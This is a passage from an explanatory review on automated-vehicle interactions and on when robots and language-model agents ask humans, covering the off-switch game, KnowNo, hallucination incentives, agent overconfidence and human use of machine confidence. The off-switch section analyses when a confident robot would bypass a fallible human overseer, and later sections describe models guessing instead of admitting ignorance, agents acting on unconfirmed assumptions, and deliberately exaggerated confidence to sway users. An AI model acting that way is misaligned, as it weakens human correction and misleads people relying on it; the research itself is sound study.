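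Rahmani and colleagues also conclude that human drivers exploited Lyft's caution. They estimated, moment by moment, which vehicle would arrive first if neither changed speed. Drivers who went ahead of a Lyft car had often been on course to arrive second. For Waymo, the researchers found no significant difference between encounters where the automated car went first and those where it went second, and they describe its behaviour as close to human. But the measured difference at crossings was only somewhat smaller for Waymo (0.133) than for Lyft (0.184), so the Waymo recordings may have contained too few cases for a significant result.

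People also seem to have trouble telling what automated cars will do. When an automated car went first at a crossing, the human driver behind it needed to brake harder than when following another person, at 0.69 against 0.53 metres per second squared in the Waymo recordings and 0.88 against 0.61 in Lyft's. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that drivers could not tell whether the automated car was yielding, so they slowed down late. Even the higher figures are gentle braking, and the recordings don't show what the drivers thought. Earlier research they cite found that people's reactions depended on how much they trusted the technology rather than on how the car drove.

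The study shows that "automated car" is too broad a category to base a forecast on. A model fitted to one company's cars could predict that another company's cars will set off two seconds before they actually do. The study does not cover encounters between two automated cars, and its recordings predate Austin's current robotaxi services.

### Testing several automated cars at once

Simulation can produce encounters that are rare on the road, but most simulated tests place one automated car among vehicles that follow a script or a simple model. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a collision that such tests miss. An automated car easily avoids a scripted vehicle. When a second automated car replaces that vehicle and keeps its start and destination, the two cars react to each other and collide.

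Their method, EVITA, searches for such cases. Each scenario sets the starting positions, speeds and destinations of two or more automated cars, and the timing of any traffic lights. EVITA then works in four steps:

1. It runs the scenario and compares each car's new planned path with the one from a moment earlier.
2. It counts an interaction if the plan has changed substantially and a nearby vehicle, light or sign probably caused the change.
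3. It classifies each interaction by how the plan changed, for example further ahead or to the left.
4. It combines and alters the best scenarios to make new ones, favouring many interactions, kinds of interaction that earlier scenarios lacked, and few cars.

Cavaleri and colleagues compared EVITA with DoppelTest, an earlier method that also runs several automated cars together. DoppelTest searches directly for collisions and broken traffic rules. The researchers argue that this tends to find the same faults repeatedly, while a search for varied interactions explores more of what the cars might do.

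The tests used two driving systems. FrenetiX, an open-source motion planner for research, uses a neural network to predict how nearby vehicles will move. It drove on five simulated stretches of highway and suburban road. Apollo, a full driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, drove around a simulated block in Sunnyvale, California, with one junction controlled by traffic lights and another by stop signs.

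With Apollo, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 different kinds, while DoppelTest found 30 of 4 kinds. The researchers defined a kind by the part of the car hit, the relative speed and the angle. EVITA also found more traffic-light and speeding violations, and it generally used fewer cars per scenario, which makes a fault easier to trace. With FrenetiX, it found more kinds of collision on every map and more collisions in total on four of the five. In both systems, most collisions happened at relative speeds of about 10 or 20 km/h.

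Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. The FrenetiX results fit this, but in the Apollo results DoppelTest triggered slightly more kinds of interaction than EVITA and still found far fewer kinds of collision. Something else in the search must explain EVITA's advantage on that map, perhaps its smaller number of cars.

The collision counts show that cars running the same software can collide with each other, but not how often they would in ordinary traffic, because both methods deliberately search for dangerous situations.

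The researchers present their work as a step towards testing cars from different manufacturers together, but every scenario used either only copies of FrenetiX or only copies of Apollo. Each system works with its own simulator. The experiments therefore resemble the blocked street in San Francisco more than the one in Austin.

### Possible remedies

Messages between vehicles would address the problem most directly. If one car could announce that it will wait, the other would not have to infer this from its movements. But the receiver would still need an estimate of how reliable such announcements are. Given the losses in the yielding game, it should go only if the sender waits after at least 98% of them. The cars also need a way to break ties, since both might announce that they will wait.

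A message to one other car may not be enough. The Cybercab in the November photos was between two Waymos, so it couldn't back away from the one in front until the one behind moved. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, saw robotaxis trap each other in the same way during a power cut in San Francisco. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he points out that clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's system treats each car as independent. Waymo could coordinate its own cars without other companies, but it would need an agreement with them to clear a jam that included their cars.

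A shared convention could let robotaxis settle many encounters without exchanging messages. Rahmani and colleagues think that some standardisation of automated driving could improve safety, but they do not specify a standard. Austin could not impose one. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported in March that Texas had barred its cities from regulating automated vehicles since 2017, and that new state rules would take effect in May.

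Even a simple rule depends on both cars seeing the situation the same way. Suppose the rule is that whichever car arrives first goes first. If each car independently gets the order wrong in 10% of close cases, both cars will go in 9% of those cases and both will wait in another 9%. Cars from different companies may well judge the order differently because they have different sensors. Tesla uses only cameras, while Waymo and Zoox also use radar and lidar, a laser-based sensor (The Texas Tribune, 2026). A rule based on something easier to agree on, such as which car is heading uphill, would fail less often.

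Joint testing could reveal such disagreements before they happen on the road. Companies could keep their code secret by using a shared simulator that exchanges only sensor inputs and driving commands with each system. But the testing would take considerable effort. If three companies each released new software once a month, testing every release against the other two companies' systems would take 72 rounds a year. The tests could supply examples for checking whether a forecast is calibrated, though passing them would not show that it is.

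A car can also treat an unfamiliar vehicle as less predictable without anyone else's cooperation. The planner of Fisac and colleagues does something similar when a person doesn't behave as its model predicts. The extra caution makes sense while two cars are approaching each other at speed, because slowing down causes little delay and a collision could be severe. Once both have stopped, the same caution can keep them from moving again. In the yielding game, raising r from 0.01 to 0.3 prevents the collision, but if both cars do it, they deadlock.

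On 20 December 2025, Waymo learned how disruptive caution can be when a fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. More than 1,500 of its robotaxis stalled, and people had to retrieve at least 63 of them manually, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. In a statement quoted by Smith, Waymo said that its cars can treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation, and that a surge of these requests had created a backlog. Allison Drutchas, a Waymo attorney, later said that the usual safeguard had been counterproductive. In Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026), Drutchas said the remedy was for cars to detect when extra caution is no longer appropriate and proceed without a reply.

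When two robotaxis have both stopped out of caution, they must not start again at the same moment. Each could choose at random from 50 possible delays, spaced half a second apart, and then creep forward unless the other had already moved. They would choose the same delay 2% of the time, and otherwise the first would start after about eight seconds on average. If half a second is too short for one car to notice that the other has moved, the delays have to be further apart. Companies wouldn't need to share their forecasts, but they would have to agree that a car that sees the other start will let it through.

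## Robots and language-model agents that ask before acting

During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent remote staff so many requests for confirmation that a backlog formed. Asking a person can prevent a mistake, but every question takes someone's time, so a machine has to decide which questions are worth asking.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyses when a robot should let a person overrule it. The robot's goal is to benefit the person, but it doesn't know exactly what the person wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. Switching the robot off has a value of zero.

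Suppose the action is worth +2 with probability 0.8 and −5 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.6. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. The gain of 1.0 is the expected harm that the person prevents.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting for the person's decision is never worse than the alternatives if the person always decides correctly. Waiting is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. This holds even for a robot that is nearly certain, because it can use the information in the person's decision without losing anything by waiting.

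Calibration starts to matter when asking lowers the robot's payoff. Suppose a robot puts the probability that an action is good at 0.99. Before any deduction for asking, its expected payoff is 1.93 if it acts immediately and 1.98 if it asks and waits. The gain is only 0.05, so if a question lowers the payoff by 0.1, the robot acts without asking. If the true probability is 0.8, it gets 0.6 on average, when asking would have given it 1.5. A robot that makes the opposite mistake, assuming 0.8 when the true probability is 0.99, asks needlessly and loses only 0.05.

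With these numbers, a robot that would otherwise act should ask whenever the chance of harm is above 0.1/5, or 2%. That happens to be the threshold from the braking example.

### When the person can be wrong

The proof assumes that the person judges correctly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. Giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible, because the car's task is clear and the toddler can't tell whether the car is driving badly.

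Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with the same probability whether the action is good or bad. The last column below shows the error rate above which the robot does better by acting without asking, even if there is no penalty for asking.

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of asking a perfect judge | Highest tolerable error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.60 | 38% |
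| 0.95 | 1.65 | 1.90 | 12% |
| 0.99 | 1.93 | 1.98 | 2.5% |

Overconfidence therefore gives the robot less reason to accept a person's answer, as well as making it ask less often. A robot with 0.99 confidence should, by its own estimate, bypass anyone who is wrong more than 2.5% of the time, which probably includes most people on most subjects. If the true probability is 0.8, the robot would be better off listening to someone who is wrong a third of the time.

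A robot that is certain an action is good gains nothing by waiting, and loses something if the person might err. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the person first communicates a preference. If the person is not fully rational, the robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain. As the table shows, uncertainty alone isn't enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) works out the robot's best choice for any distribution of beliefs and human errors, whereas the original analysis of human error used a bell curve for the robot's beliefs.

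Another assumption of the game is that the robot's goal is to benefit the person. A robot with some other fixed goal would not treat being switched off as evidence that its plan was bad.

### A robot that asks when two options remain

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, built a system that decides when to ask without estimating what the answer is worth. In their example, someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. The system, KnowNo, works as follows:

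1. A language model proposes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
2. The system presents the options to the model as a multiple-choice question and takes the probability of each letter as that option's score.
3. It keeps every option whose score is above a threshold. Conformal prediction sets this threshold from 400 past scenarios in which the right answer is known.
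4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The fifth option lets the robot indicate that the right step is missing from its list. If this option is among those remaining, the person can supply a step that the model did not propose. Uber's software in Tempe had no equivalent option for a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk.

For tasks with several steps, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest score any correct step received in the task, so the success target applies to the whole task rather than to each step.

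Ren and colleagues tested KnowNo on two real robots. In one test, an arm sorted three toy food items according to a simulated person's preferences, only some of which the model had been given. In the other, a mobile robot in an office kitchen fetched items or threw them away. For example, it was told to dispose of "it" when there was an apple and a bottle of water. They compared KnowNo with a robot that never asks and with Simple Set, which adds options in order of score until their scores add up to a chosen total. The target was a correct plan in 75% of the sorting tasks and 85% of the kitchen tasks.

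| Task and method | Correct plan | Task completed | Asked for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting, KnowNo | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials |
| Sorting, Simple Set | 76% | 72% | 72% of steps, all trials |
| Sorting, never asks | 41% | 38% | Never |
| Kitchen, KnowNo | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials |
| Kitchen, Simple Set | 87% | 75% | 81% of trials |
| Kitchen, never asks | 62% | 51% | Never |

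The kitchen robot asked a question in 67% of trials, and asking raised the share of correct plans by 25 percentage points. Roughly 25 of every 67 questions corrected a mistake, and in the other 42 the model's first choice was already acceptable. That is a lot of interruption, but the robot could not identify the unnecessary questions in advance.

The guarantee doesn't require the language model to be calibrated. Ren and colleagues also ran the kitchen planning with GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model that tended to favour options D and E regardless of their content. Its poor scores made the robot ask more often, in 86% of cases, but did not increase failures, and the plan was still correct 87% of the time.

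The guarantee covers only the plan. In 11% of the kitchen trials, the plan was correct but the robot failed to carry it out. The guarantee also holds only if people answer faithfully and new tasks resemble the 400 past ones.

KnowNo also does not take the stakes into account. If the threshold is 0.25 and the model gives 0.94 to one option and 0.06 to another, the robot acts without asking, whether a mistake would mean the wrong snack or a fire. With the payoffs from the off-switch game, a 6% chance of losing 5 would justify a question that lowers the payoff by 0.1. The target is also an average over tasks, so the 15% of plans that may be wrong could all involve the microwave.

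### Asking only when the answer would change the action

In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce the number of questions a robot asks. Their method, Risk-Calibrated Interactive Planning (RCIP), predicts which intentions a person might have and plans an action for each. The robot asks only if the actions differ. For example, a person may be sorting items into "vegetables" or "produce", but if both labels refer to the same bin, the robot can put a carrot there without knowing which label the person has in mind.

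RCIP adjusts the predictor's temperature as well as the threshold for keeping an intention. The researchers tried up to 2,000 thresholds with each of five temperatures on 400 past scenarios, and kept only the combinations that passed a statistical test for meeting the limit on errors. The user can add a second limit on how often the robot asks, but if both limits are strict, there may be no combination that passes. In that case the robot needs a better predictor, because no threshold will make it both more reliable and less intrusive.

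In the first test, a simulated robot car had to get past a simulated human driver. There were five hallways, each only one vehicle wide, and the robot could ask which one the human would take. In two further tests, real robot arms helped sort household objects into the bins a person had in mind.

| Task | RCIP: correct plan | RCIP: asked | KnowNo: correct plan | KnowNo: asked | Never asks: correct plan |
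|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five hallways | 86% | 27% | 87% | 58% | 59% |
| Sorting with one arm | 76% | 87% | 75% | 98% | 58% |
| Sorting with two arms | 75% | 85% | 75% | 93% | 40% |

RCIP halved the number of questions in the simulated hallways but reduced it much less with real objects, where both methods asked in most trials. The one-arm test relied on GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images. In that test, asking in 87% of trials improved the success rate by only 18 percentage points.

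Some of the paper's other help rates are hard to reconcile with its success rates. In a fourth test, a simulated robot moved around a house with a person. Lidard and colleagues report that RCIP planned correctly in 86% of runs while asking for help in 0%, although a robot that never asked succeeded in only 61%. They also report that, with an improved predictor in the hallways, RCIP raised success from 68% to 87% by asking in 4% of runs, but asking that rarely could raise success by at most 4 percentage points. Either these help rates measure something other than the share of runs with a question, or the tables contain errors.

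Like KnowNo, RCIP assumes the person can answer usefully. It also assumes the person's intention is on a known list, so it has no equivalent of KnowNo's fifth option.

### Why language models guess

People who ask a language model a question usually want it to say when it doesn't know the answer. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

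Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to two stages of training. In the first, a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can't work out the ones it hasn't learned. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect the resulting model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

A model at this stage is often well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. But it generates text by sampling from its probabilities, so it will still state a birthday to which it assigns a low probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that such a model would have to be miscalibrated to avoid errors on facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays. They stress that this result applies to models fitted to text, and that a system need not make errors if it answers from a database and otherwise replies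 "I don't know".

Later training could teach the model not to answer when it is unsure, but most tests discourage this. They give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. This grading also gives no credit for asking the user to clarify a question, so it discourages the behaviour that KnowNo is designed to produce.

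They propose that each question state a confidence level, t, and that a wrong answer lose t/(1 − t) points. A correct answer still earns one point and "I don't know" earns zero. If the model's probability of being right is p, the expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is positive only if p is greater than t. With t at 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. An answer with an 80% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1, and one with a 95% chance has an expected score of 0.5. (For a t of 0.75, the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.)

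The braking rule has the same form. Driving on is 1 unit better than braking if the other driver stays in lane and 49 units worse if the other driver cuts in. A penalty of 49 corresponds to a t of 0.98, so the car should drive on only if it is more than 98% sure that the other driver will stay in lane.

Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the penalty because a model otherwise has no information about how cautious to be. Testers can then vary t and check whether the model answers fewer questions, with fewer errors, as t rises. The researchers call this behavioural calibration. A practical advantage is that the model never has to output a probability.

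The penalty can't correct a model's confidence during a test. If t is 0.9 and a model is right on 70% of the questions where its internal confidence is 95%, it will keep answering those questions and lose an average of 2 points on each. The penalty helps only if developers respond to the low score by changing how they train the model.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, has a benchmark that penalises wrong answers. It contains 3,000 questions on subjects such as law, health and software engineering. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced it, explains that the questions test what models can recall without a search tool. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

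wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

The rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get right. In late October 2026, it was 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*.

These differences are too large to be noise, and they concern a habit that developers can change. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that the rate fell from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. The rate also depends on the effort setting. Gemini 4 Carbon's was 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort.

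But a model with a lower hallucination rate can give less reliable answers. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and declines 10. Its hallucination rate is 50%, and 89% of the answers it gives are right. A second model answers 20 correctly, gets 8 wrong and declines 72. Its rate is only 10%, but just 71% of its answers are right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the benchmark, 8%, belongs to a small model called LFM3-1.7B.

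The rate also leaves out questions that a model declined but could have answered. *Know2Guess* (2026) measured both kinds of error in smaller models. Qwen3-8B declined every question it should have declined, but also 36% of those it was supposed to answer. Llama-3-8B declined only 11% of the questions it should have declined. The most reliable model, Qwen3.5-9B, declined 92% of those questions and only 6% of the ones it was supposed to answer.

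A full test of calibration would need the model's probability for each answer, which the hallucination rate doesn't use. A perfectly calibrated model could still have a high hallucination rate if it answers whenever its chance of being right is above 10%. The problem would then be its threshold, which the user could correct by stating a higher one.

Artificial Analysis now penalizes wrong guesses in its overall ranking of models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this benchmark a weight of 10% and avoiding wrong answers a weight of 5%. If a model gets half the questions right and guesses wrongly on half of the rest, answering one more question improves its score only if the answer has about a 67% chance of being right. This gives developers some reason to discourage guessing. The scheme differs slightly from what Kalai and colleagues proposed, because the threshold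 depends on the model's other results and isn't stated in the questions.

### Agents that forecast their own success

Tasks such as fixing a bug in a program or researching a question on the web take a language-model agent many steps. To decide whether to continue, ask or give up, the agent needs to estimate the probability that the whole task will succeed. Several studies in 2026 asked agents for this probability at different stages of a task and found them overconfident at every stage.

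*Blind Spots* (2026) asked models to forecast their chance of completing tasks in a computer terminal before they started, based only on the task description. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, 22 for Tmax-9B and 38 for Qwen3.5-9B. On the harder one, the gaps were 15, 24 and 41 points. The models lowered their forecasts for the harder tasks, but by less than their success rates fell.

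*Last Step Matters* (2026) collected forecasts during long tasks. Halfway through, average confidence was 77%, but only 31% of the tasks succeeded. The expected calibration error was 0.46, equal to the gap between those averages, which means the forecasts were not too low on average at any level of confidence. With the payoffs from the off-switch game, an agent that can't ask anyone should act only if its chance of success is above 71%. An agent that relied on the 77% figure would act, even though the actual success rate was well below that threshold.

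*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found that agents overestimated the success rate even when they reviewed completed attempts. Google's Gemini predicted success in 77% of cases, but the true rate was 22%. Telling agents to look for bugs instead of just judging the result tended to give the best calibration, but they were still overconfident. The paper warns against using such prompts as a reason to reduce human oversight.

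These figures come from older or smaller models than the leading ones of December 2026, so the gaps may have changed. Developers could use recorded outcomes to correct forecasts that are too high, as they do for traffic forecasts. But *Last Step Matters* found that early confidence barely distinguished the tasks that would fail from those that would succeed, so a correction would turn nearly every halfway forecast into about 31%. The agent would then be calibrated but have no basis for choosing which tasks to ask about.

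*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a test of this ability. At each step, the agent estimates the chance that the whole task will succeed, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the test compares that estimate with the final result. The test doesn't measure whether each step is correct, because a long task usually has many acceptable routes.

It also separates foresight from the effects of task difficulty and stage, which can be mistaken for it. Suppose an agent states 90% confidence on every easy task and 40% on every hard one. Across all tasks, its confidence will be higher on average for successes than for failures, even though it can't tell which easy task is about to go wrong. Combining forecasts from different stages can mislead in a similar way, since an agent at step 40 is in a different position from one at step 2.

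### Choosing the moment to ask

An agent that checks each step separately can also fail to ask when it should. If a task depends on 50 decisions and the agent has an independent 99% chance of getting each one right, it has only a 61% chance of getting them all right. If it asks only when its chance of getting a single decision right falls below 98%, it will never ask, even though it will fail about four tasks in ten.

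The value of a question also changes during a task. Suppose someone tells an agent to delete old customer records but doesn't define "old". If the agent asks immediately, it may interrupt the person for a date that is in the company's written policy. But the answer comes too late if the agent has already deleted the records. The best time to ask is after the agent has checked the available files and before it does anything that the answer could show to be a mistake.

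*LHAW* (2026) tests this by removing information from the instructions for long tasks and checking for three failures: the agent starts critical work before asking, asks too few questions to recover even half of the missing information, or fills the gap with an assumption it never confirms. The last failure, which *LHAW* labels "false confidence", looks like competent work until someone discovers the assumption.

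*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured how the benefit of a clarification depends on when the agent receives it, and compared this with when models actually ask. No frontier model naturally asked in the best period for any of the kinds of missing information studied. The models ranged from one that asked too much, in 52% of sessions, to one that never asked.

Better forecasts of success would help only if they came early enough. In *Last Step Matters*, confidence was better calibrated at the final step than halfway through, but by the final step a wrong assumption may already have shaped all of the agent's work.

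## What people do with a machine's stated confidence

When a machine asks a person to decide, this helps only if the person decides well. A machine can also state its confidence and let people judge how much to rely on it. If people took a calibrated probability at face value, they would choose well on average, but in experiments people often combine it with their own judgement in ways that waste some of the information.

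### Drivers who can see how unsure the car is

In a 2013 experiment, Helldin, Falkman, Riveiro and Davidsson showed some drivers of an automated car how uncertain the system was, using seven bars in the instrument cluster. According to Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues in *Automation Transparency*, these drivers spent more time looking away from the road and doing other tasks than drivers without the bars, yet they took control of the car faster.

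Kunze and colleagues tested 34 people in a driving simulator. The car drove itself along a motorway for 20 minutes while the driver solved visual puzzles on a tablet. The fog varied among four densities, and only one group had a display, which showed a heartbeat that rose from 50 beats per minute in clear air to 140 in the thickest fog. The car asked the driver to take over only once, in thick fog, seven seconds before it would have hit a stopped vehicle.

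| | With display | Without display |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest time to collision | 2.8 s | 1.6 s |
| Hardest sideways acceleration | 1.6 m/s² | 2.5 m/s² |
| Time to first steering or pedal input | 2.1 s | 2.4 s |

The group with the display kept a larger margin, measured by time to collision, which is how long the car would take to hit the obstacle if nothing changed. They also swerved less sharply. The difference in how soon the groups reacted was not statistically significant, unlike in the 2013 experiment.

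The display probably helped because drivers were already watching the road. As the fog thickened, they moved about 22% of their viewing time away from the puzzles. Drivers without the display could see the same fog, but their trust in the car did not vary with it.

But drivers who had the display also reported more effort and solved fewer puzzles, even in clear air, because they kept checking it. The 2013 drivers had been able to spend more time on other tasks, so the results conflict on whether such a display frees people's attention.

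The heartbeat was based on visibility rather than on a probability computed by the car. The only failure also occurred when the display was at its maximum. Even a calibrated system sometimes fails when its stated uncertainty is low, and drivers who have learned to relax at 50 beats per minute might then do worse than drivers with no display. A display would have helped the operator in Tempe only if Uber's software had converted its repeated changes in classification into a measure of uncertainty.

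### A number on the front of the car

*Uncertainty on Display* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways for a driverless car to show its confidence to pedestrians, who can't see the instrument cluster. In virtual reality, 26 people crossed a street at night in front of the car. In two conditions, the car braked smoothly and displayed "Pedestrian Detected" on its exterior with a confidence of either 90% or 20%. In the other two, it showed no number but slowed down, sped up and slowed again, more erratically when its confidence was supposed to be low.

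People trusted the car more and felt safer when it displayed a number, and also when the confidence was high. But the experiment had no condition in which the car braked smoothly without a number, so people may have preferred numbers partly because they disliked cars that speed up while someone is waiting to cross.

The participants also disagreed about what the number meant. In interviews, seven thought it showed the car's certainty, six its accuracy in detecting them, and four its battery level. A probability can be calibrated only with respect to a particular event, and people can't use it properly if they think it refers to a different event.

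Suppose everyone had understood the number as the chance that the car would yield. With the losses from the braking example, 1 for waiting and 50 for a crash, a pedestrian should step out only if that chance is above 98%, so they should wait at both 20% and 90%. One participant said they would feel safe to cross at 90%, while another felt insecure even at 95%. The second participant's caution fits these losses better. The numbers were invented and the car always stopped, so Luo and colleagues measured how a number changes people's feelings but not whether it helps them cross at the right time.

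### Better-placed trust without better decisions

Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, measured decisions by asking 72 people to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from eight facts, such as age, occupation and education. After some practice, each person made 40 predictions, and after each one they could keep their own answer or use the model's. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right about similar people, and the researchers had checked that these figures were accurate.

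Showing people the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust the model. They chose its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while people who did not see the confidence relied on the model about equally often at every confidence level. But seeing the confidence did not make the final answers more accurate.

The reason is that people and the model did poorly on the same cases. On average, people were right 65% of the time and the model 75%, and people were less accurate than the model at every level of its confidence, even the lowest. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already.

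In an invented example, a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 55% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Someone who always follows it is right 75% of the time. Someone who follows it on the easy cases and uses their own judgement on the hard ones does better than that if they are right on more than 55% of the hard ones.

| Person's accuracy on easy cases | Person's accuracy on hard cases | Joint accuracy |
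|---|---|---|
| 65% | 65% | 80% |
| 80% | 50% | 72.5% |

Both people are right 65% of the time on their own. The first improves on the model's results because they know something useful about the cases it finds hard. The second decides just as carefully when to trust the model, but makes its results worse.

Zhang and colleagues tried to give some participants information that the model lacked by withholding marital status from the model. This made no significant difference to the benefit of showing the model's confidence. But withholding marital status lowered the model's accuracy only from 84% to 83%, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if people knew something important that the model didn't.

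The researchers also tested explanations by showing nine other people a chart of how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The charts had no detectable effect on when people trusted the model, but a test with so few people could miss a modest effect.

### The case for exaggerating

If people give too little weight to advice, a machine might help them more by overstating its confidence. *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* (Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou, 2022) tested this on four tasks: identifying the period of a painting, the city in a photograph, sarcasm in a comment, and a person's income level. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice on the same slider, and could then move their mark. The advice was presented as an AI's but was the average answer of earlier participants. It was right about 80% of the time and roughly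 calibrated.

In the first round, people changed their answers only about half the time. The researchers trained a model of this behaviour and used it to choose a new confidence to display. If A is the log-odds of the original confidence in the recommended answer, the displayed confidence is

1 / (1 + exp(−(αA + β)))

With α = 1 and β = 0, the machine's stated confidence stays the same. A larger β raises the confidence of every recommendation but never changes which answer the machine recommends. For example, α = 1 and β = 1 raise a confidence of 65% to 83%.

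Suppose someone puts the chance that a painting is Baroque at 30% but has no useful information beyond the machine's advice. The machine's calibrated figure is 65%, so "Baroque" is the better answer. If the person moves halfway towards that figure, they end at 47.5% and still answer "not Baroque". If the machine instead displays 83%, the same adjustment takes them to about 57%, and they answer "Baroque".

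The researchers then recruited 50 new people for each task and showed some the machine's original confidence and others the exaggerated version. Exaggeration increased people's final accuracy on nearly all the tasks. When the researchers repeated the painting and city tasks in the UK, again with 50 people each, exaggeration raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points overall (8.5 for paintings and 1.7 for cities).

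This is evidence against assuming that calibrated advice always produces the best decisions. Calibration guarantees a good result to someone who acts on the forecast as stated, and these participants did not. But the experiment favoured any method of making people listen more, because the advice was much more accurate than unaided people (90% against 64% on paintings). Exaggeration also makes wrong advice more persuasive, so its benefit depends on how good the advice is. In the researchers' simulation, exaggeration gained 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate and 0.7 when it was 75% accurate.

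Exaggerating a forecast's confidence requires an accurate model of the user. A person who already takes the advice at face value would believe an answer had an 83% chance of being right when it had a 65% chance. That does no harm if they only have to pick the likelier answer, but if they should act only above 75%, they would act when they shouldn't. An exaggerated forecast suits only the users and decisions it was tuned for, while a calibrated one can serve people for whom mistakes have different consequences.

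Users can also lose trust in exaggerated advice. Participants knew the advice's overall accuracy, but in the first round they received no feedback on individual questions, and Vodrahalli and colleagues did not study how people adapt over time. Suppose the person in the painting example learns that answers marked 83% are right only 65% of the time, and then moves only a third of the way towards the advice. They end at 48%, back on the wrong side of 50%. If the machine returns to stating 65%, they end at 42%, further from the right answer than before the exaggeration began. Measuring how quickly real users would lose trust requires a longer experiment with feedback.

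The researchers accept that their method can mislead users and call it unsuitable for practical use. In a car, people would have strong reasons to notice the exaggeration, because they can see the outcomes and errors have serious consequences.

### Confidence that fits the person's own

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, offer a different explanation of why calibrated confidence can serve people badly. They assume that a rational person becomes more willing to act as their own confidence or the machine's goes up. They prove that, in some situations, no one who behaves this way can make the best decisions, even with a perfectly calibrated machine.

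In an invented example, a doctor and a program each make a yes-or-no judgement about whether patients would benefit from a treatment, and the four combinations of their judgements are equally common.

| Doctor's confidence | Program's probability | Share who benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 5% |
| Low | 60% | 90% |
| High | 40% | 75% |
| High | 60% | 30% |

The program is calibrated. Among patients it gives a 40% chance of benefiting, 40% do benefit (the average of 5% and 75%), and the same calculation works for 60%. The doctor's confidence is also informative, because slightly more patients benefit when it is high. But when the program's estimate and the doctor's confidence are both high, the program and the doctor may have relied on the same misleading symptom.

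The best policy treats only the patients in the middle two rows and is right 82.5% of the time. But a doctor who treats those patients will also treat the ones in the last row, because both judgements are at least as favourable there. The doctor is then right only 72.5% of the time, and no other rule of this kind does better.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call a machine's confidence human-aligned if the event is never less likely when the person's confidence, the machine's, or both are higher and neither is lower. In that case, at least one of the best possible decision rules is also a natural one, in which higher confidence never makes the person less likely to act.

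Multicalibration is one way to achieve it, with the person's levels of confidence as the subgroups. The program would learn the doctor's confidence and then report 5%, 90%, 75% or 30%. The doctor could treat everyone above 50% and be right 82.5% of the time. Unlike exaggeration, this makes the stated probabilities more accurate. But the program has to ask for the doctor's judgement before giving advice, and its designers need enough past cases at each level of the doctor's confidence.

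The researchers looked for this effect in existing data from 471 people on the four tasks that Vodrahalli and colleagues used. Advice improved people's answers on every task, but people with advice did better than the advice alone only on the city task, where the alignment was closest. A comparison of four tasks can't show that alignment was the cause, and the researchers advise caution about the conclusion.

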